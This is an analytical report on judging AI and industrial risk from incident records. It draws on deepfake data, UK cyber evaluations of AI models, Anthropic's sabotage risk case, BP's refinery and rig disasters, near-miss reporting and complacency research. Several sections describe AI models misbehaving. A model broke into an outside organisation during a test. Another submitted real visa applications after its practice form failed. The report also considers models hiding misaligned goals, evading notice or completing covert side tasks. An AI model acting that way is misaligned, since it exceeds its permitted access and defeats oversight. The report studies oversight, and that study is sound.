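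Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2025 review, the institute reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, while the experts had given it 8.6 per cent.

The result favours the experts on that question by 3.7 to 1, but both they and the superforecasters badly underestimated the pace of progress. That ratio should not be applied to forecasts of extinction, because someone can expect fast progress and also expect people to keep control. Still, the result weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate of extinction risk merely because they have done well on other subjects.

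A government can't avoid relying on some estimate of extinction risk. If it ignores the risk, it acts as if the probability were too small to matter, and it has no better reference class for that belief than for a higher estimate. Suppose a policy would cut the probability by a tenth. With about 8 billion people alive, that would save 24 million lives on average if the probability is 3 per cent, 3 million if it is 0.38 per cent, and 800 if it is one in a million.

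A cheap policy might be worthwhile at either group's median forecast in the tournament, so nobody would have to settle which group was right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is stronger against an expensive policy that is worthwhile only at the experts' median.

### Deepfakes after 2022

A record of everyday harm avoids most of these problems because it contains many similar cases, but it can still go out of date. Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database.

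| Period | Months | Incidents per month | Incidents, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to December 2022 | 70 | 0.3 | 23 |
| January 2023 to January 2025 | 25 | 6.7 | 167 |
| February to September 2025 | 8 | 13.2 | 106 |

At the end of 2022, a forecaster would have had nearly six years of data. The method behind the rule of three would have given a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.47 incidents a month. The average over the next 25 months was 14 times that limit. The forecaster would have calculated correctly but assumed that the rate would stay the same.

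Some of the rise in recorded incidents probably reflects greater public attention. Abraham and colleagues used Google searches for "deepfake" to measure public interest. They estimate that going from no interest to peak interest would multiply recorded incidents by about 13, less than the actual rise. The estimate is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with attention having no effect. They also think the database missed many early cases on underground forums, so the old base rate was too low even for its own time.

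Abraham and colleagues also lacked a good measure of exposure. They used the number of GitHub stars, which are bookmarks on a code-sharing site, for eight deepfake programs. A star doesn't show that anyone made a deepfake, and the measure leaves out commercial apps. By 2025, incidents per star had fallen back to about their long-run average, just as the raw incident count peaked. They leave open whether deepfake software had become less harmful in use or stars had simply increased faster than incidents.

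The date of the change also depends on the choice of measure. The main analysis puts it in March 2022, while other settings move it to September 2021 or February 2022. When the same series is divided more finely, the adjusted rate first rises clearly above its average in January 2023.

The face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion came out too late to explain the March 2022 change, although Abraham and colleagues link it to their release. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Roop's GitHub page to 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's to 17 August 2023. Both programs also came too late to explain the January 2023 rise, but they may have helped to keep the numbers high afterwards.

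The new base rate remained uncertain even with more data. Abraham and colleagues fitted three standard forecasting methods to the series and got 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year. The lowest forecast is based on the surge being a peak that has passed, and the highest on it being the start of a trend.

### Simulated networks in 2026

Tests of AI hacking went out of date within months. The UK AI Security Institute builds simulated computer networks and measures whether AI models can take them over without human help. One network, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

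The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) compares that model with eight others, which together had made at least 95 attempts without a complete takeover. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts. Treating the other models' attempts as repeated trials of a single technology would have put the chance of success at no more than about 3 per cent. At that rate, the chance of three or more successes in ten attempts is about 0.3 per cent.

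Many of the other models' attempts had smaller computing budgets, so the comparison is not quite fair. Counting steps instead of takeovers would also have made the result less surprising, because the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, already averaged 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Claude Mythos Preview.

In May the institute tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's finding that this version also solved a network called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. The improvement exceeded earlier trends by so much that The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* described reliable forecasting as uncertain.

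The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

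| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Eight other models | The Last Ones | 0 of at least 95 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
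| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra has 11 runs because a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The cleanest comparison is Zero Energy, where an older OpenAI model never succeeded and two newer ones always did. If GPT-5.6 Sol had gone a year without breaking into a well-secured network, that would have been almost no evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra could.

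These results measure what the models can do, but an incident also requires someone to misuse a model or a model to misbehave. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start, so the test doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so expense would deter few attackers. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

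Poor safety records also go out of date. Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of the danger per conversation from chatbots' responses to suicidal users at the start of 2025 would have overstated that danger more than sevenfold by the end of the year.

### Discounting an old record

When a developer updates a system, its old record is rarely worthless and rarely as good as before. A simple way to handle this is to estimate the chance, c, that the update has made the old record irrelevant:

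Estimated failure rate = (1 − c) × rate from the old record + c × rate expected without the record

Suppose that c is 5 per cent and that somebody with no record to go on would expect the system to fail in 1 per cent of tasks. The table applies Laplace's rule to the old record.

| Clean tasks before the update | Estimate if the record still applies | Estimate after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.33 per cent | 0.36 per cent |
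| 10,000 | 0.01 per cent | 0.06 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 per cent | 0.05 per cent |

The update hardly changes the estimate when the record is short, but after a million clean tasks it raises the estimate 500-fold. A longer record would not help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 5 per cent chance that the record no longer applies. Testing the new version helps far more. If a bad update would cause failures in exactly 1 per cent of tasks, 300 clean tasks with the new version would cut the estimate from 0.05 per cent to about 0.003 per cent.

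The estimate therefore depends heavily on c, which nobody can read off the old record. It takes knowledge of what the developer changed.

### The argument from earlier models

Anthropic made a detailed case of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers whether the model might sabotage an organisation that uses it, for example by tampering with safety research, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The worst possibility was that the model had "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning that it consistently pursued a harmful aim in many kinds of situation and took care to hide it.

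Part of Anthropic's case rests on earlier models, which many people had used, some for important work. If any of them had been pursuing such goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs, and it had seen none. Opus 4.6 was similar to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and abilities, so it was very unlikely to have such goals either.

Anthropic states that this reasoning can't show that all its future models will be safe, because it depends on three conditions. The company must have experience deploying a model that had similar training and was not dramatically less capable than the new one. That experience must also have produced no significant early warning signs, even though the company had a good view of how people used the model and researchers inside and outside it were actively looking. The conditions about training and capability are reasons to think c is small, while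 the one about warning signs concerns detection probability.

Earlier models provide only limited evidence about whether a new model has a hidden goal. Each model counts as a single case, even if it has had a million conversations, because training either gave that model a hidden goal or did not. If ten models had turned out to have no such goals, Laplace's rule would give an 8 per cent chance that the next one did. Anthropic called the chance for Opus 4.6 very low, so most of its confidence has to come from other evidence.

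Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6's training gave it little reason to seek power. Its researchers had trained misaligned models and found that small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce consistent or subtle misbehaviour. They had also tested Opus 4.6 in simulated scenarios and found no sign of dangerous coherent goals. Anthropic did not think any one part of its case was sufficient.

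When researchers told models to carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, Opus 4.6 did significantly better than earlier models. Behaviour that Anthropic would have noticed in Opus 4.5 might therefore escape notice in Opus 4.6, so the incident record of earlier models may be a less reliable guide to newer ones. Anthropic found the result concerning but judged that it did not significantly undermine its other conclusions.

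Anthropic also described two ways the argument could fail. Somebody could secretly corrupt the training data, which might change a model's goals without changing its abilities. Or a model might decide that it must not get caught and do nothing noticeable for many months, in which case a clean record would not be evidence of safety. Anthropic thought a model at the current level was very unlikely to adopt that strategy before clumsier failures appeared. That is a version of the argument that small accidents come before large ones, and it is more convincing when a new model improves modestly on the last one than when it improves a lot.

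The risk from small changes between models accumulates, even if each release looks safe compared with the one before. If each new model had a 2 per cent chance of differing from its predecessor in some dangerous way that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such change over ten releases would be 18 per cent.

When the report appeared in February, Anthropic did not know that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation during a cybersecurity test in January. It found the intrusion only in August, during the transcript searches. The report's argument concerned ordinary use, so an intrusion during a test does not directly contradict it. But a company should find it easier to monitor its own tests than its customers' work, so the late discovery is a reason to doubt how much Anthropic could see of that work.

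The intrusion is only weak evidence of dangerous coherent goals, and Anthropic's later investigation found none. The test had instructed the model to break into a computer, and a model with a secret long-term plan would have little reason to draw attention to itself that way. The January intrusion fits much better with two less systematic problems that the February report had allowed for. The report assumed that Opus 4.6 might behave dangerously in rare, untested situations, and it listed honest mistakes in high-stakes work as a possible cause of sabotage.

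The larger effect is on how much the absence of warning signs could reassure Anthropic. Suppose it had initially put the chance that Opus 4.5 had dangerous goals at 5 per cent. If it had a 95 per cent chance of noticing signs of such goals, seeing none would lower that figure to about 0.3 per cent. If it had only a 60 per cent chance of noticing them, the figure would fall to about 2 per cent. Knowing about the intrusion in February would have been a reason to assume the lower chance of noticing, though it would not have shown that any model had dangerous goals.

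## Measures that register danger late, and measures that register it early

A lack of warning signs is reassuring only if people are watching something that would change before the harm occurred. The oil company BP watched its workers' injury rates closely, and they improved. Explosions then killed 15 people at one of its refineries in 2005 and 11 on a drilling rig it had hired in 2010. People at both sites had celebrated the injury record on the day of the explosion.

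### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that made petrol ingredients. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack, formed a vapour cloud and caught fire. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Insurance Journal (2012) reports that contractors in temporary trailers nearby had just returned from a lunch celebrating their low injury rate.

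In July 2004 the refinery's managers had told a visiting executive that the rate of recordable injuries was the "best ever". Three workers died at the site that year. Other figures were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of times a year that hazardous material escaped from pipes and vessels rose from 399 to 607. The share of process safety tasks that staff finished on time fell from 95 to 79 per cent, against a target of 90. ("Process safety" is the industry's name for preventing leaks, fires and explosions.)

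BP had the relevant numbers, but its executives relied on injury rates. The company's vice-president for health and safety in refining told the Chemical Safety Board that executive leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because those rates had improved.

Prophetic documents are easy to find after a disaster, and some are less prophetic than they look. Eight days before the explosion, a business plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". But 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years, or about three every four years, so the base rate already implied roughly one death in that time. The leak count is better evidence, because it had risen by half in two years and measured the kind of failure that causes explosions.

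### Why slips and explosions part company

After the explosion, BP set up an outside panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it had process safety under control (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). Most workplace injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person. A company can prevent many of them with better boots, handrails and driving rules. Explosions come from corroded metal, faulty instruments, excess pressure and bad procedures, which those measures do not fix.

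Suppose a refinery has 50 injuries a year, and neglected maintenance raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. An explosion is now 20 times more likely, but the injury count is still about 50. The count will most likely stay there for decades and rise only after an explosion, too late to help prevent it.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists other plants that had good injury records before serious accidents. A Phillips chemical plant had gone several million working hours without an injury that kept anyone off normal work before explosions killed 23 people in 1989. In 2010 a Tesoro refinery won a national safety award a few weeks before an explosion killed seven people there.

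This list shows that a low injury rate doesn't guarantee process safety, but not that the two are unrelated. The board investigates accidents, so it has no matching list of plants with low injury rates that never exploded, and there must be many of those. A careful manager may well be good at preventing both injuries and explosions, in which case a low injury rate would be weak evidence of process safety. BP treated it as strong evidence when better evidence was available.

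Regulators also relied on injury rates. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, concentrated its inspections on sites where those rates were high. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, OSHA made only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although fatal accidents happened there from 1985 to 2005.

### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, sent managers to the Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico. Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)* says they planned to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. The captain was showing the visitors round on the evening of 20 April 2010 as the well began to fail, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion* (2011).

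The crew was sealing the well so that another team could return to it later. The cement at the bottom had not formed a proper barrier against the oil and gas, and staff misread the pressure test that should have revealed this. They then removed the heavy drilling fluid that was also holding the oil and gas down. The Chemical Safety Board found that the well flowed for almost an hour before anyone noticed. By the time the crew closed the valves on the seabed, gas had already risen past the valves. It reached the rig and exploded.

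If a type of accident hasn't happened in seven years, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at 0.43 a year. Seven years without a lost-time injury is an impressive record, but a rate of 0.43 blowouts a year would be appalling.

The rig's staff did have an earlier sign of danger. On 8 March, oil and gas had entered the same well for 33 minutes before anyone realised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). Transocean recorded the event but listed no corrective action, and neither company investigated what it meant for safety. How quickly a crew notices such an inflow is a measure of its ability to prevent a blowout, and this crew had been slow to notice the last one.

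Some safeguards had also failed before the explosion. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, an audit that same month found severely corroded electrical equipment in areas where gas could collect. The crew routinely set some gas detectors not to sound an alarm, because false alarms woke people up. False alarms are a real drawback of early warnings, and they help explain why people switch the warnings off.

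Tony Hayward, then BP's chief executive, told staff in July 2010 that the main injury measures had all been falling and called the accident "a terrible exception to that trend". But those measures tracked a different kind of event, so the accident was not an exception to their trend.

### Heinrich's ratio

People have long believed that small accidents track large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

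Heinrich's original data have not survived, so nobody can check the numbers. In later editions, he said the ratio applied to accidents of the same kind, and he counted any lost-time injury as major, including a broken wrist, so the ratio was never a claim about disasters such as refinery explosions.

A fixed ratio is plausible within a single kind of accident. Most people who trip on a stair are unhurt, a few get bruises and occasionally someone breaks a leg, so halving the trips should roughly halve the broken legs. The ratio becomes unreliable when different hazards are added together. The table uses an invented site where slips cause one death per 1,000 minor injuries and leaks cause one death per ten.

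| | Minor injuries | Expected deaths | Minor injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Leaks | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Whole site | 1,010 | 2 | 505 |
| Whole site after an 80 per cent cut in slips | 210 | 1.2 | 175 |

The campaign against slips cuts minor injuries by 79 per cent and expected deaths by 40 per cent, so it is worthwhile. But a manager who believed in the fixed ratio would think deaths had also fallen by 79 per cent. If leaks then doubled, minor injuries would rise only from 210 to 220, while expected deaths would rise from 1.2 to 2.2, more than before the campaign.

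People can make the same mistake with AI. A chatbot's rate of invented citations may be some evidence of how often it invents medical advice, since in both cases the model states things it has no basis for. It is much weaker evidence of whether an agent will get out of a test environment, which also depends on network settings, access rights and monitoring. A fall in total "AI incidents" could come almost entirely from fewer invented citations.

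### Harm that arrives years later

A measure can also be late because the harm itself is slow. Suppose a product injures people exactly ten years after they use it, and use grows by 20 per cent a year. Today's injuries come from the use of ten years ago, which was 1/1.2^10, or 16 per cent, of today's. Even a perfect count of injuries would show less than a sixth of the yearly harm that today's use will cause. In general:

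Share of harm visible today = 1/(1 + growth rate)^(delay in years)

| Yearly change in use | Two-year delay | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 100 per cent | 25 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Up 20 per cent | 69 per cent | 40 per cent | 16 per cent |
| No change | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Down 20 per cent | 156 per cent | 305 per cent | 931 per cent |

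The bottom row shows the opposite error. When use is falling, injuries from earlier use keep appearing, so a product that people have nearly abandoned looks more dangerous than ever.

Real delays vary from person to person, so some of the harm becomes visible sooner. If delays averaged ten years but followed an exponential distribution, in which many are short and a few very long, 35 per cent of the harm would be visible instead of 16. The early cases would then deserve far more attention than their number alone would justify.

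Asbestos is the standard example of a danger that case counts register late. *Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) describes how a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned about the dust in 1898. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, often appears several decades after exposure, so for much of the twentieth century the number of cases was a poor measure of how many people the industry was harming at the time. Britain did not ban the last type in use until 1999. The report cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 people in the Netherlands.

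The case studies in the 2001 volume were mostly of dangers that turned out to be real, and choosing such cases can make early warnings look more reliable than they are. The agency's second volume, published in 2013, addressed this problem in a chapter on false alarms by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. They examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and judged that regulators had acted against a nonexistent danger in only four, including the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu and the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin.

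Four out of 88 is lower than most critics of precaution would have guessed, but it doesn't measure how often warnings are wrong. The other 84 included risks that scientists were still debating and alarms that no regulator had acted on, so a false alarm that everyone sensibly ignored would not count towards the four. The result does show that critics' lists of regulatory blunders are unreliable.

Most AI harms in the public record happen quickly. Fraud, break-ins and bad advice can hurt someone within days, so this kind of delay gives little reason to distrust a low count of them. Possible slow harms are the loss of human skills, emotional dependence on chatbots, and security flaws in AI-written code that go unnoticed until an attacker finds them.

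Some evidence suggests that using AI may weaken doctors' skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during bowel examinations. Within months of its introduction, the share of examinations done without AI in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. But the researchers did not assign doctors to AI at random, so changes in the patients or the workload could have contributed to the drop.

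The evidence on dependence is weaker. In a four-week trial of 981 people by MIT and OpenAI researchers in 2025, those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more, and the trial was too short to show what happens over ten years.

Nobody therefore knows whether AI causes a long-delayed harm, as asbestos does. A lack of cases would prove little, because AI use has grown so fast. Trout and colleagues' index of AI use grew about 19-fold from 2023 to 2025, so if a harm took two years to appear, the cases in 2025 would reflect the use in 2023, which was about 5 per cent of the 2025 level.

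### What to count instead

The Chemical Safety Board describes leading indicators as checks on whether a safety system is working, such as whether staff inspected equipment on time or completed the repairs that an earlier investigation called for. It classes near misses as lagging because they follow a failure, but this report counts them as leading because the harm has not happened yet.

Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than incidents. If a company's AI agents attempt 100 seriously unauthorised actions a year and its safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, the year produces 99 near misses and one incident.

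| | Attempts | Near misses | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Attempts double | 200 | 198 | 2 |
| Safeguards miss twice as many | 100 | 98 | 2 |

If attempts double, the company still has a 41 per cent chance of seeing at most one incident, so the incident count may well look normal. But near misses would rise from 99 to 198, which would be hard to overlook.

In the bottom row, though, the risk doubles while near misses go down. Someone who tracked only near misses would see a slight improvement. The company has to measure the safeguards separately, for instance by planting 1,000 harmless imitations of an unauthorised action and counting how many get through. A rise from about 10 to about 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

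Some failures leave no time for a near miss. The main example in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* is the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 installed software that accidentally reactivated old code. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Near misses are most informative when a person or a safeguard can regularly stop errors before they cause damage.

### How aviation collects near misses

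In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

NASA has collected confidential reports of such events in the United States since 1976. It has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. Pilots have a selfish reason to report, because the aviation regulator generally does not fine or suspend a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days. This protection excludes crimes and accidents. NASA warns users that the number of reports does not measure how often an event happens, because reporting is voluntary.

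Oil drilling had no such system for its near misses. The Los Angeles Times describes an earlier close call on a Transocean rig in the North Sea, where the valves on the well worked in time. Transocean did not fully share the findings with crews elsewhere.

At OpenAI in 2026, the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in did not even reach another team in the same company.

### The American guidance of October 2026

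The US national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) have since given companies shared terms for such events. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents, which it calls "super intelligence" (SI) agents.

An "SI control incident" is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the task or keeping humans in charge. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent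 risk of doing so".

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies the first definition to a case Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. No one was harmed, so a count of harm would have left the case out, but under the guidance it looks like a control incident.

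By the same definition, the unauthorised channel that OpenAI's staff saw in May was probably already a control incident, and at least a near miss. Anthropic's four intrusions are slightly harder to classify, because the company had told the models to break into other computers. They probably count, since the guidance covers actions outside the intended task and mentions agents that exploit people's configuration mistakes.

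The definition deliberately leaves out a lot. If a criminal tricks an agent into stealing data, that is not primarily a control incident, because the agent was following instructions. A company could therefore report no control incidents in a year when criminals misused its agents every day. That is fine as long as nobody treats the figure as a measure of AI risk in general.

The word "significant" is also open to judgement. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until companies use the same scale, differences between their totals will mostly reflect differences in their definitions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists sharing incident information as work still to do.

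Hoefer expects a collection of reports to show which controls fail repeatedly and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. The second finding would be as valuable as the first, because people could stop worrying about some of those behaviours. But he points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report exactly what a company knew and when. Pilots get some legal protection in return for reporting. AI companies can't get the same protection under the voluntary guidance, and mandatory reporting covers only events above the legal thresholds.

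### When the early measures go wrong

People can improve a leading indicator without improving safety. In 2003, Texas City's managers dropped the completion of process safety tasks from their bonus formula, and the completion rate fell. The bonus may have led people to do the work, or only to record it as done. The Chemical Safety Board found that staff at the refinery had marked critical steps in the start-up procedure as done when they were not, and had signed off the position of the trailers without seriously analysing the danger. Some of the tasks behind the 95 per cent completion rate in 2002 may also have been signed off without being done properly.

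Punishing people for reporting bad news has a similar effect. According to the refinery's 2005 plan, staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. Of eight earlier releases from the vent system involved in the explosion, three were not in any company database, and BP had investigated only two as safety incidents. If an AI company paid managers for keeping near misses low, it would probably receive few reports of near misses even if many occurred.

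A rise in reports can be good news. If staff report a fifth of 99 near misses, the company hears of about 20. If it persuades them to report three-fifths, it hears of about 59, though the danger hasn't changed. Automatic logs depend less on people's willingness to report, at least if the monitors work. NIST, NSA and CISA include checking the monitors among their ten practices. If reports triple while logged attempts per agent hour stay flat, the company has probably improved its reporting.

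Leading indicators also give many warnings that are not followed by a disaster. The trade magazine ISHN reported that consultants who inspected BP's refineries for the Baker panel found overdue equipment tests and thinning pipes that staff had ignored. The consultants also said that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five of its US refineries. Texas City was one of the five, and none of the others had an explosion as large as the one there. Five refineries are too few to tell whether the other four were lucky or their problems were less dangerous than they looked. Replacing a neglected pipe is still worthwhile because it costs far less than an explosion, but shutting down all five refineries would have been harder to justify on that evidence.

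It is hard to show that tracking such indicators prevents disasters. In its review 20 years after Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board listed developing and tracking safety performance indicators among the industry's significant advances, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*. But large explosions are rare, so it will take many more refinery-years to learn whether this better measurement has made them rarer.

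## How a quiet record reduces precaution

If nothing goes wrong for a while, people may decide that a technology is less dangerous, then take fewer precautions or use it more. This increases the danger while the safety record still looks good. Safety researchers call this drop in vigilance complacency.

Suppose a company's AI agents attempt one seriously harmful action a year on average. Staff start by reviewing everything the agents do, and they stop 90 per cent of the harmful actions they review. After each quarter without an incident, the company halves the share of actions it reviews.

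| Quarter | Share of actions reviewed | Incidents to expect per year at that level | Chance of a quiet quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 per cent | 0.10 | 98 per cent |
| 2 | 50 per cent | 0.55 | 87 per cent |
| 3 | 25 per cent | 0.78 | 82 per cent |
| 4 | 12.5 per cent | 0.89 | 80 per cent |

By the fourth quarter, the risk is almost nine times what it was at the start. The company still has a 56 per cent chance of getting through the whole year without an incident, in which case its managers will probably think the cuts were sensible.

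The quiet first quarter gave the managers almost no reason to cut precautions. With full review, the chance of a quiet quarter is 98 per cent if the agents attempt one harmful action a year and 100 per cent if they never attempt any. If the agents were harmless, the cuts would save money without reducing safety, but to find out, the managers would have to ask how many harmful actions the reviewers had stopped.

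The example depends on people taking fewer precautions when incidents are rare. There is decent evidence that they often do, but the evidence is stronger for individuals in experiments than for companies and governments.

### Learning the odds from experience

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had 100 students in Israel choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real money.

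One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points, worth 2 cents each, and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who had learned by pressing buttons.

Much of the difference came from small samples. The typical student made only about 15 presses per problem, or about seven on each button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing a loss that occurs one time in ten. Of the 25 students who sampled this gamble, 12 saw the big loss less often than the true odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Only six of the other 13 did.

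Six out of 13, or about 46 per cent, is not far from the 36 per cent among students who had read the odds. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error could explain the whole effect, in which case the students were judging sensibly from unrepresentative evidence. Barron and Ursino argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that people give rare events too little weight even after allowing for sampling error. One possible reason is that people give more weight to recent outcomes, which usually don't include a rare loss. In the original experiment, the second half of a student's presses predicted 75 per cent of the final choices and the first half only 59 per cent.

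Which explanation is right matters little for safety, because real experience also comes in small samples. If an AI agent makes a serious mistake once in 200 tasks, an office worker who gives it 50 tasks has a 78 per cent chance of seeing none.

When the rare event was a prize of 32 points instead of a loss, 48 per cent of the students who had read the odds tried for it, compared with 20 per cent of those who had sampled, so recklessness alone does not explain their choices. Giving a rare event little weight is not always a mistake. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents who read that figure may worry more than doctors who have vaccinated many children and never seen a seizure, and the doctors are right to recommend the vaccine.

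### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss should be more informative than an uneventful day because it shows how an accident could happen, but people often take it as good news. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

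In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley found that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so their choices may not have been rational. Someone could state the risk correctly in a meeting and still act as if it were smaller. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, a 2021 paper, attributes such choices to people neglecting the base rate and giving too much weight to the details of the case in front of them.

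The effect also appears with natural disasters. According to Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, people who had experienced a near miss saw less risk even when they had information suggesting that the risk was high. One such near miss is a hurricane that turns away at the last moment, which does not reduce the risk from the next hurricane.

Whether people find a near miss reassuring or alarming depends on how they interpret it. On PreventionWeb, the hurricane researchers explain that almost any near miss can be taken as evidence that the threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. A homeowner whose house survives because a tree happened to block a mudslide might conclude that the house is safe there or that it was nearly destroyed. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article from an American occupational health association, therefore overstates the finding when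 it calls the research "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to be reassured than alarmed.

A later study by the same group tested this with hurricane evacuations, cruises during hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes the study's conclusion that people take more precautions if they see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. So after an AI agent tries to delete a database, a company's staff may react differently if they are told "our safeguards worked" than if they are told how many safeguards the agent got past, even if both statements are true.

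### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Supervising an automatic system is harder than choosing between gambles, because the danger may come after hours in which nothing happens. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on how well people do this. They found that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners were susceptible, and simple practice did not eliminate the problem.

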